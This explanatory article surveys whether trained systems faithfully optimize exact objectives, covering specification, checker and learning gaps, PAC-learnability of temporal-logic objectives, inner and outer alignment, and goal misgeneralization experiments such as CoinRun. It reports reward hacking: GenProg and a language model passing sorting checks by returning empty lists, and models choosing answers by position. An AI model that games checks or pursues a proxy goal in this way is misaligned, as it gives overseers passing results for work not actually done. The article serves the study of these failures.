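# Can trained systems be made to faithfully optimize a precisely specified mathematical objective?

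## What would it mean for a trained system to optimize an objective faithfully?

In machine learning, an engineer chooses a numerical measure, and a computer adjusts a program's millions or billions of internal numbers to improve its score. Nobody writes the resulting system's inner workings by hand. People can state some measures exactly, such as whether a list is in order, a proof is valid, or a chess position is checkmate. Training on an exact measure often produces a system that roughly maximizes it, but researchers in learning theory, program verification and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend) have found several separate ways in which this fails.

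### Objectives, policies and the training signal

A formal objective is a function f, stated completely in mathematics or code, that gives a value f(x) to every candidate x in some set X. A candidate may be a list, a proof or a whole way of behaving. To optimize f is to find a candidate that attains its maximum:

x⋆ = arg max f(x), over all x in X.

Most systems have to respond to a situation, so what training chooses is a policy π, the rule by which the system turns what it observes into an action or output: a = π(s). Reinforcement learning trains policies from numerical rewards. Its standard goal, as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets it out, is the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards,

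V(π) = E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ)],

where R is the reward function and E averages over chance in the environment and in the policy. Regret measures the shortfall. For an environment M, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines it as

reg(M, π) = V⋆(M) − V(M, π),

where V⋆(M) is the best value any policy can achieve there. An optimal policy has zero regret.

Training almost never evaluates the objective on all cases. Engineers draw n examples, compute the average loss Lₙ(θ) of a network with parameters θ (a loss is a penalty, so lower is better), and apply gradient descent,

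θ ← θ − α∇Lₙ(θ),

which moves the parameters a small step, scaled by α, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Then they repeat this many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning the examples are the system's own attempts, and a typical update makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

The loss is often a stand-in for the real objective, because a score of "right or wrong" has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Networks that output text usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes them for giving the correct next symbol a low probability. Training on a stand-in can make a network worse at the real objective. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes a result of Guy Van den Broeck's in which a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, started with weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, but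 could lose that exact solution when trained further on instances of the same problem.

Training uses the objective to make a long series of small corrections to the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) notes that once training ends, the network's output "no longer depends on the base objective" (the criterion used in training). By contrast, a search program can sort a list by evaluating f on every possible ordering and returning the best one. If someone edits f to favor decreasing order, the program returns decreasing lists on its next run, whereas a trained network doesn't change until someone retrains it. This kind of search takes a lot of computation, since a list of 16 different numbers has about 21 trillion orderings and a list of 50 has about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Engineers often combine the two methods by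 having a trained network propose candidates and an exact program check them, in which case any guarantee comes from the exact program.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that updates the network, and that nothing in the update makes reward the network's goal. Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, and acknowledges value iteration as an important exception. Value iteration keeps an estimate for every state, updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states until they settle, and provably ends with an optimal policy. Turner replies that the conditions of such theorems do not hold for a system acting in the real world, which cannot try everything.

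### Three gaps in a system that sorts lists

Suppose engineers want a system that puts numbers in increasing order. Their objective gives an output a score of 1 if no adjacent pair is out of order, and 0 otherwise. An empty list has no adjacent pairs, so it scores 1. A system that always returns an empty list has zero regret but is useless. This is a specification gap, a difference between what people intended and what the formula rewards.

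GenProg is a program that repairs software by evolving variants of the code and keeping those that pass more tests. In an evaluation by MIT Lincoln Labs, it had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests measured whether the output was in order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) recounts that GenProg passed the tests by making the program return an empty list every time. GenProg used evolutionary search rather than gradient descent, but *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that a language model used the same trick to exploit an incomplete sorting specification.

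*Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm as a function whose output, for every input list, is sorted and is a permutation of the input. Without the permutation condition, a program could return an empty list for every input and still count as correct. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) distinguishes full from partial post-conditions, which are statements that a program's output must satisfy. A full post-condition accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one, while a partial one accepts every correct output and some wrong ones too. Sortedness alone is therefore partial. So is "the result is in the array" for a program that should find the largest number in an array, because the smallest number also passes. Partial conditions are easy to miss because every correct program satisfies them, so testing them on correct programs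 does not show that they also accept wrong outputs.

If the engineers have the full definition but the program that scores the outputs checks the order of only the first 100 items, lists of 80 still get the right score. Given a list of 500, however, a system can sort the first 100 items, append the other 400 untouched and get full marks, although the formula assigns that output a 0. This is a checker gap, a difference between the formula and what the scoring program accepts or rewards. More training does not close it, because the faulty behaviour scores as high as the correct one. Raising the measured reward while the true objective stagnates or falls is known as reward hacking. Which gap a case belongs to depends on which formula was written down. If the Lincoln Labs researchers had started from the full definition and tested only for order, GenProg's empty list would be an example of a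 checker gap.

Finally, even if the formula and the checker are both right, a network trained on lists of 50 items may sort those perfectly but fail on lists of 500. This is a learning gap, where the system falls short of the objective even though the training program computes it correctly.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) produced a small example of this gap in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained small transformers with two attention layers (the parts that select which items in the sequence to draw on) to sort lists of 16 different integers. Every batch was a fresh random draw with correct answers, and the networks reached 100% training accuracy, but each learned one of two algorithms. "Single-stage" networks kept their accuracy when the researchers removed the second attention layer, while "two-stage" networks needed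 both layers. Only the two-stage networks could sort longer lists almost perfectly.

The objective was the same throughout, but the random starting weights determined which algorithm a network learned. With both layers initialized at the same scale, 26% of 100 networks learned the two-stage algorithm. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.01 to 0.013 increased that to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. A preference for simple solutions would not have helped either, because when the same researchers trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. These are tiny models on a toy task, and whether starting weights matter in the same way for large models trained on natural data is an open question.

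### Three strengths of "faithful"

The weakest thing one can mean by a faithful system is that its average regret is low on the kind of input it trained on. If training inputs s come from a distribution μ, and each input counts as its own small environment, the condition is

E[reg(s, π)] ≤ ε, for s drawn from μ,

with ε some small tolerance. Ordinary statistical learning aims at this. A worst-case guarantee asks for more, namely low regret on every permitted input:

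sup reg(s, π) ≤ ε, over all permitted s,

where sup picks out the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound). György and colleagues call the pursuit of this standard exact learning, and show that it amounts to doing well under every possible distribution of inputs. The most demanding sense concerns the mechanism. A system has an internal aim if some process inside it represents f and selects outputs because they score well on f.

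Good average performance does not imply good worst-case performance. György and colleagues give an example in which two rules compare the halves of a string of d binary digits, reading each half as a number. The first rule outputs 1 when the left number is at least as large as the right, and the second outputs 1 only when the left number is strictly larger. They disagree only on ties, which occur in random strings with probability 2^(−d/2), or about one in a quadrillion when d is 100. If the objective is the first rule but a system learns the second, its average error is negligible, yet it is wrong on every tie. A learner needs on the order of 2^(d/2) random examples to distinguish the rules reliably, because with fewer it has probably never encountered a tie. The second rule is then a proxy, a different function that agrees with the objective in most of the cases seen in training.

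The sorting networks show the same failure without any astronomical numbers. The single-stage networks had perfect measured accuracy on random lists of 16 numbers but could not sort even short runs of consecutive integers. Numbers close in value are rare in short random lists and become common as lists grow. In a list that contains every number in the vocabulary, every number has a close neighbour. Gatmiry and colleagues think this is a main reason the single-stage networks break down on longer lists.

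A system can also behave perfectly on every input without having an internal aim. Merge sort splits a list in two, sorts each half and merges them. It sorts every list correctly, but it contains no definition of a sorted list and never scores candidate outputs against each other. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Behaviour alone cannot establish that a system meets this definition. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because a human designed it to, but it runs no optimization. The better sorting networks seem closer to merge sort than to search. The evidence suggests that their first attention layer supplies a rough upper bound on the next number, and the second looks for the next number below that bound.

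Having f as its internal aim does not guarantee that a program will have low regret. The program could represent f perfectly but search so poorly that it seldom finds a good candidate.

Researchers disagree about how to define an internal aim. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* argues that "optimizer" covers two broad kinds of process, selection and control, and that the search-based definition includes only selection. A thermostat is an example of control, since it steers a room towards a temperature without comparing alternatives. Under Turner's behavioural test, a system is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, whatever its internals look like. This test is easier to run on a network whose internals nobody can interpret, but it covers only the choices that testers think to offer.

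### Inner and outer alignment

Alignment researchers care about the internal aim because nobody can list in advance the situations that a general-purpose system will meet. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the standard vocabulary. When a trained network is itself an optimizer, they call its internal criterion the mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the match between what the designers intend and the base objective used in training, and inner alignment is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. In their illustration, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" are the same objective. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might skilfully pursue either, even though the training reward was correct. Competent pursuit of a proxy in new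 situations, after training on a correct reward, is called goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) stresses that it can occur even when people specify the goal perfectly.

A specification gap is a failure of outer alignment. The learning gap is broader than a failure of inner alignment in the original sense, which requires the trained system to have an objective of its own. A sorting network can fail on long lists without having one. The terms are also now used more loosely. Steven Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), applies "inner alignment" to a learned value function whose estimates agree with the reward that actually follows, and warns that the terms have two uses. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both describe two routes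 to misalignment, a flawed specification and a wrong generalization from training. A faulty checker counts as a flawed specification under that division. For proofs and programs, it is useful to distinguish a faulty checker from a flawed formula, since the two are separate pieces of text and people can repair one without changing the other.

A perfect formal statement of what an AI system should do, perhaps even a goal about the physical world, would help only if training could make a system follow it. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training does not do this by default. Even hard training on an exact loss function does not create an internal representation of that function that the system keeps pursuing in new environments. The main evidence is evolution, which selected for the spread of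 genes and produced humans who do not explicitly pursue it. That is a single case, and Hubinger and colleagues, who use the same comparison, say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Turner reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, such as reaching a red object. Training on an objective therefore does not guarantee that the system will internally aim at it, but this argument does not rule out such an aim, and Turner grants that some reinforcement learning algorithm might produce one. Learning theory can prove a good deal about average and worst-case regret, but no theorem settles whether training gives the networks now in use an internal aim at the objective.

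## Which formal objectives can be learned with a guarantee?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an environment in which a system acts step by step. It consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a starting state s₀, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π produces an infinite path through the states, and the objective assigns each path a number. The policy's value V(π) is the expected value of that number. The learner is given the states and actions but not P, so it has to try actions and observe where they lead.

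An unlucky learner may see misleading samples, so no algorithm can guarantee a good policy every time. Theorists instead ask for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An algorithm is PAC for an objective if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ that the user picks, it returns after N samples a policy π̂ with

Pr[V⋆ − V(π̂) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

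In words, regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on P, because P is not known beforehand. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, also require that N grow at most polynomially in these quantities. The guarantee is worst-case over all MDPs of a given size, but within each MDP it concerns an average. It applies to behaviour and implies nothing about an internal aim.

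### Rewards that fade or stop

Two common objectives meet the PAC standard. The finite-horizon objective adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps H. The discounted objective adds them up forever but multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, attribute both results to the fact that rewards in the distant future have little effect on the total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, everything after step 917 adds at most 0.01 to a total that can reach 100. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, point out that small errors in the transition probabilities also change the value of both objectives only slightly. A learner can therefore estimate these probabilities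 by counting observed transitions, compute the best policy for its estimate, and get close to the true optimum.

The theorem assumes a manageable number of states, because the learner must repeatedly visit every state and action that matters. This is infeasible if, for example, every ordering of a 16-item list is a separate state. The theorem also assumes thorough exploration. The R-MAX algorithm achieves this by treating any action it has tried too few times as if it led to the best possible outcome, so the policy that looks best keeps leading it to try actions it has little data on. This works in a simulator that can be reset, but a physical robot may break while exploring.

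The guarantee covers the table of counts and the exact planning step that uses it. Systems with too many states for a table use a neural network to estimate values for states they have never visited, and these proofs do not cover those estimates.

### Objectives without a deadline

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about infinite sequences of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking programs. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for "at the next step" (X), "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). "Eventually reach the goal" is written F goal. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up. Under an LTL objective, a policy's value is the probability that its path satisfies the formula. Researchers took up LTL for reinforcement learning because hand-made reward functions often fail to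 capture what their designers want, while formulas like these are exact and short enough to read.

Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any path determine whether it holds. "The light is on now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. "Eventually reach the goal" is not, because a path that has not reached the goal after a billion steps may still do so. "Always stay upright" is not finitary either. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for "always" objectives of this kind.

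The proof of the negative half uses two environments that look identical until a rare event happens. Each has a waiting state g, a goal h, a dead end q and two actions. In the first environment, each step in g has probability p of moving the system, to h if the action is a₁ and to q if it is a₂. Otherwise the system stays in g. In the second environment the two actions swap roles. Repeating the right action reaches the goal with certainty in either environment, because each attempt has the same positive probability of success and the number of attempts is unlimited. But a learner that has seen no move out of g can't tell which action is right. For any policy, the probabilities of reaching h in the two environments add up to 1, so when ε is below one half, no policy is near-optimal in both.

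N samples include a move out of g with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. From this Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p),

which, for δ below one half, grows without limit as p approaches 0. Whatever N the designer of an algorithm fixes in advance, some environment with the same few states and actions defeats it. To cover all other non-finitary formulas, they show that each has a repeating path whose verdict a detour could reverse at any later point, and they relabel the two environments so that the rare move is that detour. They also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on the counterexample, with p ranging from 0.1 down to 0.001. The algorithms did find near-optimal policies, but the number of samples they needed to do so 90% of the time kept climbing as p fell.

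Suppose, for example, that one action reaches the goal with probability 0.000001 per step and another never reaches it. Under "eventually reach the goal", the first action has value 1 and the second has value 0, the largest difference possible. Yet 10,000 samples of the first action contain at least one success only about 1% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01.

In the other 99% of cases, the data for the two actions are the same. In the two-environment problem, a learner needs at least 1.6 million samples to be right 90% of the time, and an engineer who does not know p cannot tell whether 1.6 million is enough.

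Now replace the formula with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by 0.99 per step. The first action's value falls to

0.000001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0001.

A learner that never discovers this action loses almost no discounted reward. So the PAC guarantee for discounted reward holds here only because discounting gives late successes almost no weight.

"Always" objectives are just as fragile. Alur and colleagues give an example in which an action keeps the system in a safe state with probability exactly 1, so repeating it is certain to satisfy "always stay safe". If the true probability is 0.999999999, the system is certain to leave the safe state eventually, and the value drops from 1 to 0. No finite amount of testing can rule out a flaw that small. Over a million steps, however, the same flaw lowers the chance of staying safe by only about 0.1%.

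### Ways to recover a guarantee

The simplest remedy is to add a deadline. "Reach the goal within a million steps" is finitary and therefore learnable. Under this objective, the one-in-a-million action has a value of about 0.63. The learner may need a very large number of samples, but engineers can calculate that number in advance because they know the deadline. For many practical purposes, a generous deadline loses nothing people care about.

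Yang and colleagues (2023) give a general condition, uniform continuity, under which an objective can be learned with a guarantee. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two paths that agree for the first H steps have values within ε of each other. Discounted reward is uniformly continuous, but "eventually reach the goal" is not, because two paths can agree for any number of steps and still have values 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable in terms of samples. If a program can also compute the objective to any desired precision, the whole learning procedure is computable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though they conjecture that it covers most PAC-learnable objectives in the literature.

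Their proof cuts each path off at H and treats every possible history up to that point as a separate state. They drop the requirement that N grow only polynomially, because the number of histories grows exponentially with H. With two states, two actions and a horizon of 100 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ full-length histories, or about 10⁶⁰. The theorem shows that a guarantee exists for all these objectives, but a usable algorithm for any one of them has to exploit more of that objective's structure.

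Knowledge of the environment can also restore a guarantee. Perez and colleagues give a PAC algorithm for omega-regular objectives, which are the conditions on infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognize and include all of LTL. The algorithm needs one extra input, the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy in a finite environment, every path ends up circulating forever in some final set of states, and what happens there determines whether the path meets the objective. T is the number of steps within which a path has, with probability at least 1 − ε, visited every state of such a set twice, even under the slowest policy that looks only at the current state. Given T, the algorithm explores optimistically, as R-MAX does, and needs a number of samples polynomial in T and the usual quantities.

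In the example with the one-in-a-million action, T is about 4.6 million steps for ε = 0.01. Someone has to supply T or an upper limit on it. Perez and colleagues show how to calculate a limit from the smallest non-zero transition probability, but it is very loose. The limit is about 21 trillion steps even if the example has only two states.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, use an algorithm that guesses the missing number instead. In stage k, it assumes that no non-zero transition probability is below 1/2ᵏ, and it halves its tolerance and allowed failure probability at each stage. For the one-in-a-million action, the assumption first becomes true at stage 20. They prove that, with probability 1, there is some stage after which every policy the algorithm outputs is exactly optimal. This is stronger than convergence, and in their experiments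 optimal policies appeared quickly. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities and on how much better the best policy is than the next best, so an engineer who stops the algorithm cannot tell whether it has reached it. Other methods return a policy with a bound on its regret. This better reflects what the data support, although Yang and colleagues note that the bound can be 1, which is uninformative for a probability.

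### Translating a specification into rewards

Most reinforcement learning software maximizes rewards, so engineers who start from a logical formula usually translate it into rewards. A common method is to give a reward whenever the system reaches a state that the formula favours, and to discount later rewards. The best policy under these rewards can differ from the best policy under the original formula.

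Suppose an agent can choose between the one-in-a-million action and a gamble that reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.001 and otherwise leads to a dead end. Repeating the one-in-a-million action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, repeating that action is worth about 0.0001 and the gamble is worth 0.001, so a perfect maximizer of discounted reward chooses the gamble. This is a checker gap under the definitions used for the sorting system, because the formula gives every arrival at the goal equal value, while the training signal gives more reward for earlier ones.

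Raising the discount factor to slightly above 0.999 makes the patient action the better one again. But if its chance of success were one in a billion per step, the factor would have to exceed 0.999999. Alur and colleagues prove that, for the objective "eventually reach the goal", some environments have no combination of rewards and a fixed discount factor that preserves the optimum for every possible P, even if the rewards may depend on the entire history. Several published translations from LTL do preserve the optimum once the discount factor is high enough, but the required value depends on probabilities that the learner does not know. With any fixed settings, these stand-in objectives are PAC-learnable, as Yang and colleagues showed in detail for one of them, but that guarantee does not extend to the original LTL formula.

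Objectives can be translated more faithfully into long-run average reward. If the system earns 0 at every step before it reaches the goal and 1 at every step after, its average reward over an infinite path is 1 if it reaches the goal, however long that takes, and 0 if it never does. Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that a translation of this kind exists for every omega-regular objective, provided that the rewards can depend on a finite memory of past events. Without memory, such a translation is impossible in general. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current move, a car that visits once and then drives around forever gets the same long-run average as a car that never visits.

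However, average reward is itself not PAC-learnable, so Le and colleagues can guarantee only that their algorithm approaches the optimum in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes. A translation that makes a hard objective easy to learn has changed the objective.

### Objectives that are known but hard to maximize

PAC results of this kind mostly bound the number of samples needed. Even when engineers know the objective and the environment completely, computing the best answer can take too long. For an MDP written out as a table, finding an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the table. But many problems with short descriptions have enormous tables, because n yes/no variables define 2ⁿ states.

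In 3-SAT, the textbook case, the input is a list of clauses, each of which joins three yes/no variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but finding one that makes every clause true may be hard, since 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ assignments. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. A trained system that solved every 3-SAT input in polynomial time would be such a method, so nobody can guarantee a system like that without settling P versus NP.

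AI systems changed several related results in October 2026. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The conjecture implies that approximate solutions are often hard to improve. For instance, the Max-Cut problem is to divide a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An efficient algorithm from the 1990s always reaches at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage on all networks unless P = NP. This limit also applies to trained systems, so for such objectives even a modest worst-case bound on regret can be unattainable.

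Later in the month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is a polynomial factor times

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent still grows with n, but slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis. One of the company's research models found the algorithm, which counts the solutions as well. Many theorems about the hardness of other problems assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer establish anything about how hard those problems are. Examples include lower bounds on the time needed to find large groups of mutually connected nodes in a network.

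The result has no practical effect for now. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search method in today's SAT solvers, which records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it.

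P versus NP is still open, and in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) Fortnow judged that none of the results OpenAI had released in early October brought it closer to a solution. He also thinks it matters less in practice than it used to. Apart from breaking codes, he struggles to name a real-world problem that people could solve if P = NP but cannot tackle today by other means. Hardness results concern the worst input, and a system can fail on contrived inputs while doing very well on the inputs people actually have. These results rule out a guarantee for all inputs, which is a reason to be careful with the word "faithful" but not to expect poor performance.

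### Why there is no general test for optimality

If training comes with no guarantee, no fully general test of the finished system can supply one. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of the function that a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Returns a maximizer of f on every input" is a property of this kind for any objective f that some program can maximize.

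No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then sorts its own input by merge sort. The new program sorts every list if M halts on w, and otherwise never returns anything. A general test for "sorts every list" would therefore also determine whether M halts on w, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

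The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct, and people have proved this for merge sort and many other algorithms. The theorem also does not apply to a trained network with a fixed input size and finite-precision numbers, because such a network always halts and has finitely many possible inputs. Someone could in principle test every input, although this would take an enormous number of runs even for short lists.

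Restricting the form of a program can make it practical to test exactly. For example, a circuit built only from fixed compare-and-swap steps sorts every list of 16 items if it sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones, and there are only 65,536 of those. No such shortcut is known for transformers in general. It is often easier to check each output as it appears than to verify the program for all inputs, and a short program can check whether a list is sorted correctly. For objectives such as finding the shortest route or the cheapest schedule, it is easy to check that an answer is valid, but confirming that it is the best one requires proof that nothing better exists.

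## Does a correct reward produce the intended goal?

Nobody can test a large network on every input, so people need experiments to learn how it behaves in situations unlike its training. The maze with red doors, where an agent might learn to seek red things instead of doors, was a thought experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this failure in trained agents.

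### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network agent to play from the screen's pixels alone, using 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

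The reward was correct. The agent earned it only for reaching the coin, wherever the coin was, and scored low in the test levels, whereas a flawed reward would have given the unwanted behaviour a high score. But in the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" require the same actions and earn the same reward, so the training data could not favour either goal. If the formal objective is average reward on the training levels, an agent that always runs right may even have zero regret. The learning gap appears only when the objective also includes levels with the coin elsewhere.

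When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed the coin far less often at test time, and further randomization reduced the failures again. Even agents trained without displaced coins missed the coin less often than a policy for which it was invisible, so they had learned something about coins.

In another experiment, the proxy did not match the objective perfectly even in training. The agent moved through a maze of keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. The test mazes reversed this ratio, and there the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode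 trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys at the top of the screen.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models. The correct answer to every training question was option A, so the reward was always correct, but the models learned to choose by position. The study also measures how often a model's written reasoning supports the correct answer while the model picks A instead.

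### Why training can overlook rare exceptions

Two percent was enough in CoinRun, but it may not be enough in other environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when training can leave a proxy in place even though some training levels penalize it. The paper assumes that policies can see the whole level and that total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best achievable true reward.

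A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and so is a larger share β of the levels in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Real training rarely finds an exact optimum, so the theory assumes only that it ends with some policy whose average training reward is within ε of the maximum. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

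V_train(π) ≥ max V_train − ε

and

V_deploy(π) < max V_deploy − βC.

The proof constructs this policy. On non-distinguishing levels it optimizes the proxy, which by definition causes no loss. On each C-distinguishing level it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C. It loses at most 1 on any level, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

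Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose it is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes (α) and 90% of deployment mazes (β), and the tolerated loss in average reward is 0.02 (ε). This calculation leaves out the small discount for longer routes and assumes that the mouse can always reach the cheese and never comes across it on the way to the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner and stays there earns an average reward of 0.99 in training, and its loss of 0.01 is within the tolerance. In deployment, its average reward is 0.10 and its loss is 0.90.

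The problem can persist even when α is above ε. With α at 3%, a policy that always goes to the corner loses too much to pass. But a policy that ignores the cheese in only two thirds of the unusual mazes loses 0.02 in training, and it loses 0.60 in deployment if the mazes there are of the same kinds. An exact optimum would rule this out, because a policy with zero average regret must be optimal on every level that training can produce.

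If α is zero, as in the main CoinRun experiment, even exact optimization does not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this. It considers two objectives that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but call for very different behaviour elsewhere. An agent that is competent at the wrong objective everywhere is also optimal in training, so a training method that guarantees only a capable agent with optimal training behaviour may produce this agent.

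These theorems show that a policy pursuing a proxy can pass, but not how often training finds one. That depends on which policies the network and the training algorithm tend to produce.

### Training against an adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to replace average reward with minimax expected regret. The aim is to find the policy that minimizes

max E[reg(θ, π)], for θ drawn from Λ,

where θ is a level, reg(θ, π) is the policy's regret on it, and the maximum is over every possible distribution Λ of levels. In effect, an adversary looks at the policy and then chooses the levels on which it falls furthest short. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the regret would be 1.

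Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the minimum also satisfies

V_deploy(π) ≥ max V_deploy − ε

for every deployment distribution over the same set of levels. The proof is short. Because a policy can see which level it is in, a single policy can act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε against the worst distribution, and therefore against any other. In the cheese example, a policy that meets the 2% tolerance earns at least 0.98 in deployment. Neither α nor the proxy appears in the argument, so nobody needs to know in advance what the proxy is.

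This is the worst-case standard of faithfulness applied to levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies of this kind stay within ε of optimal under every shift. Theorem 2 therefore identifies the right requirement but not a way to meet it. It also weakens when the policy observes only part of its level. Two levels may then look the same but require different actions, so some regret is unavoidable. Once a policy has reached this minimum on the worst levels, improving on easier ones does not reduce its worst-case regret.

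An adversary that minimized reward would not work, because it could choose unsolvable mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, in most runs about 80% of the adversary's stock was mazes with unreachable cheese, and 18% was ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did not learn to perform well, even on ordinary mazes. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero on an unsolvable maze.

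In the main experiments, the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The standard method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed distribution. The alternatives, regret-based unsupervised environment design methods, keep a stock of levels on which the current policy seems to have high regret and train on those. A simple version only replays levels it has already drawn. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of them, for example by moving walls.

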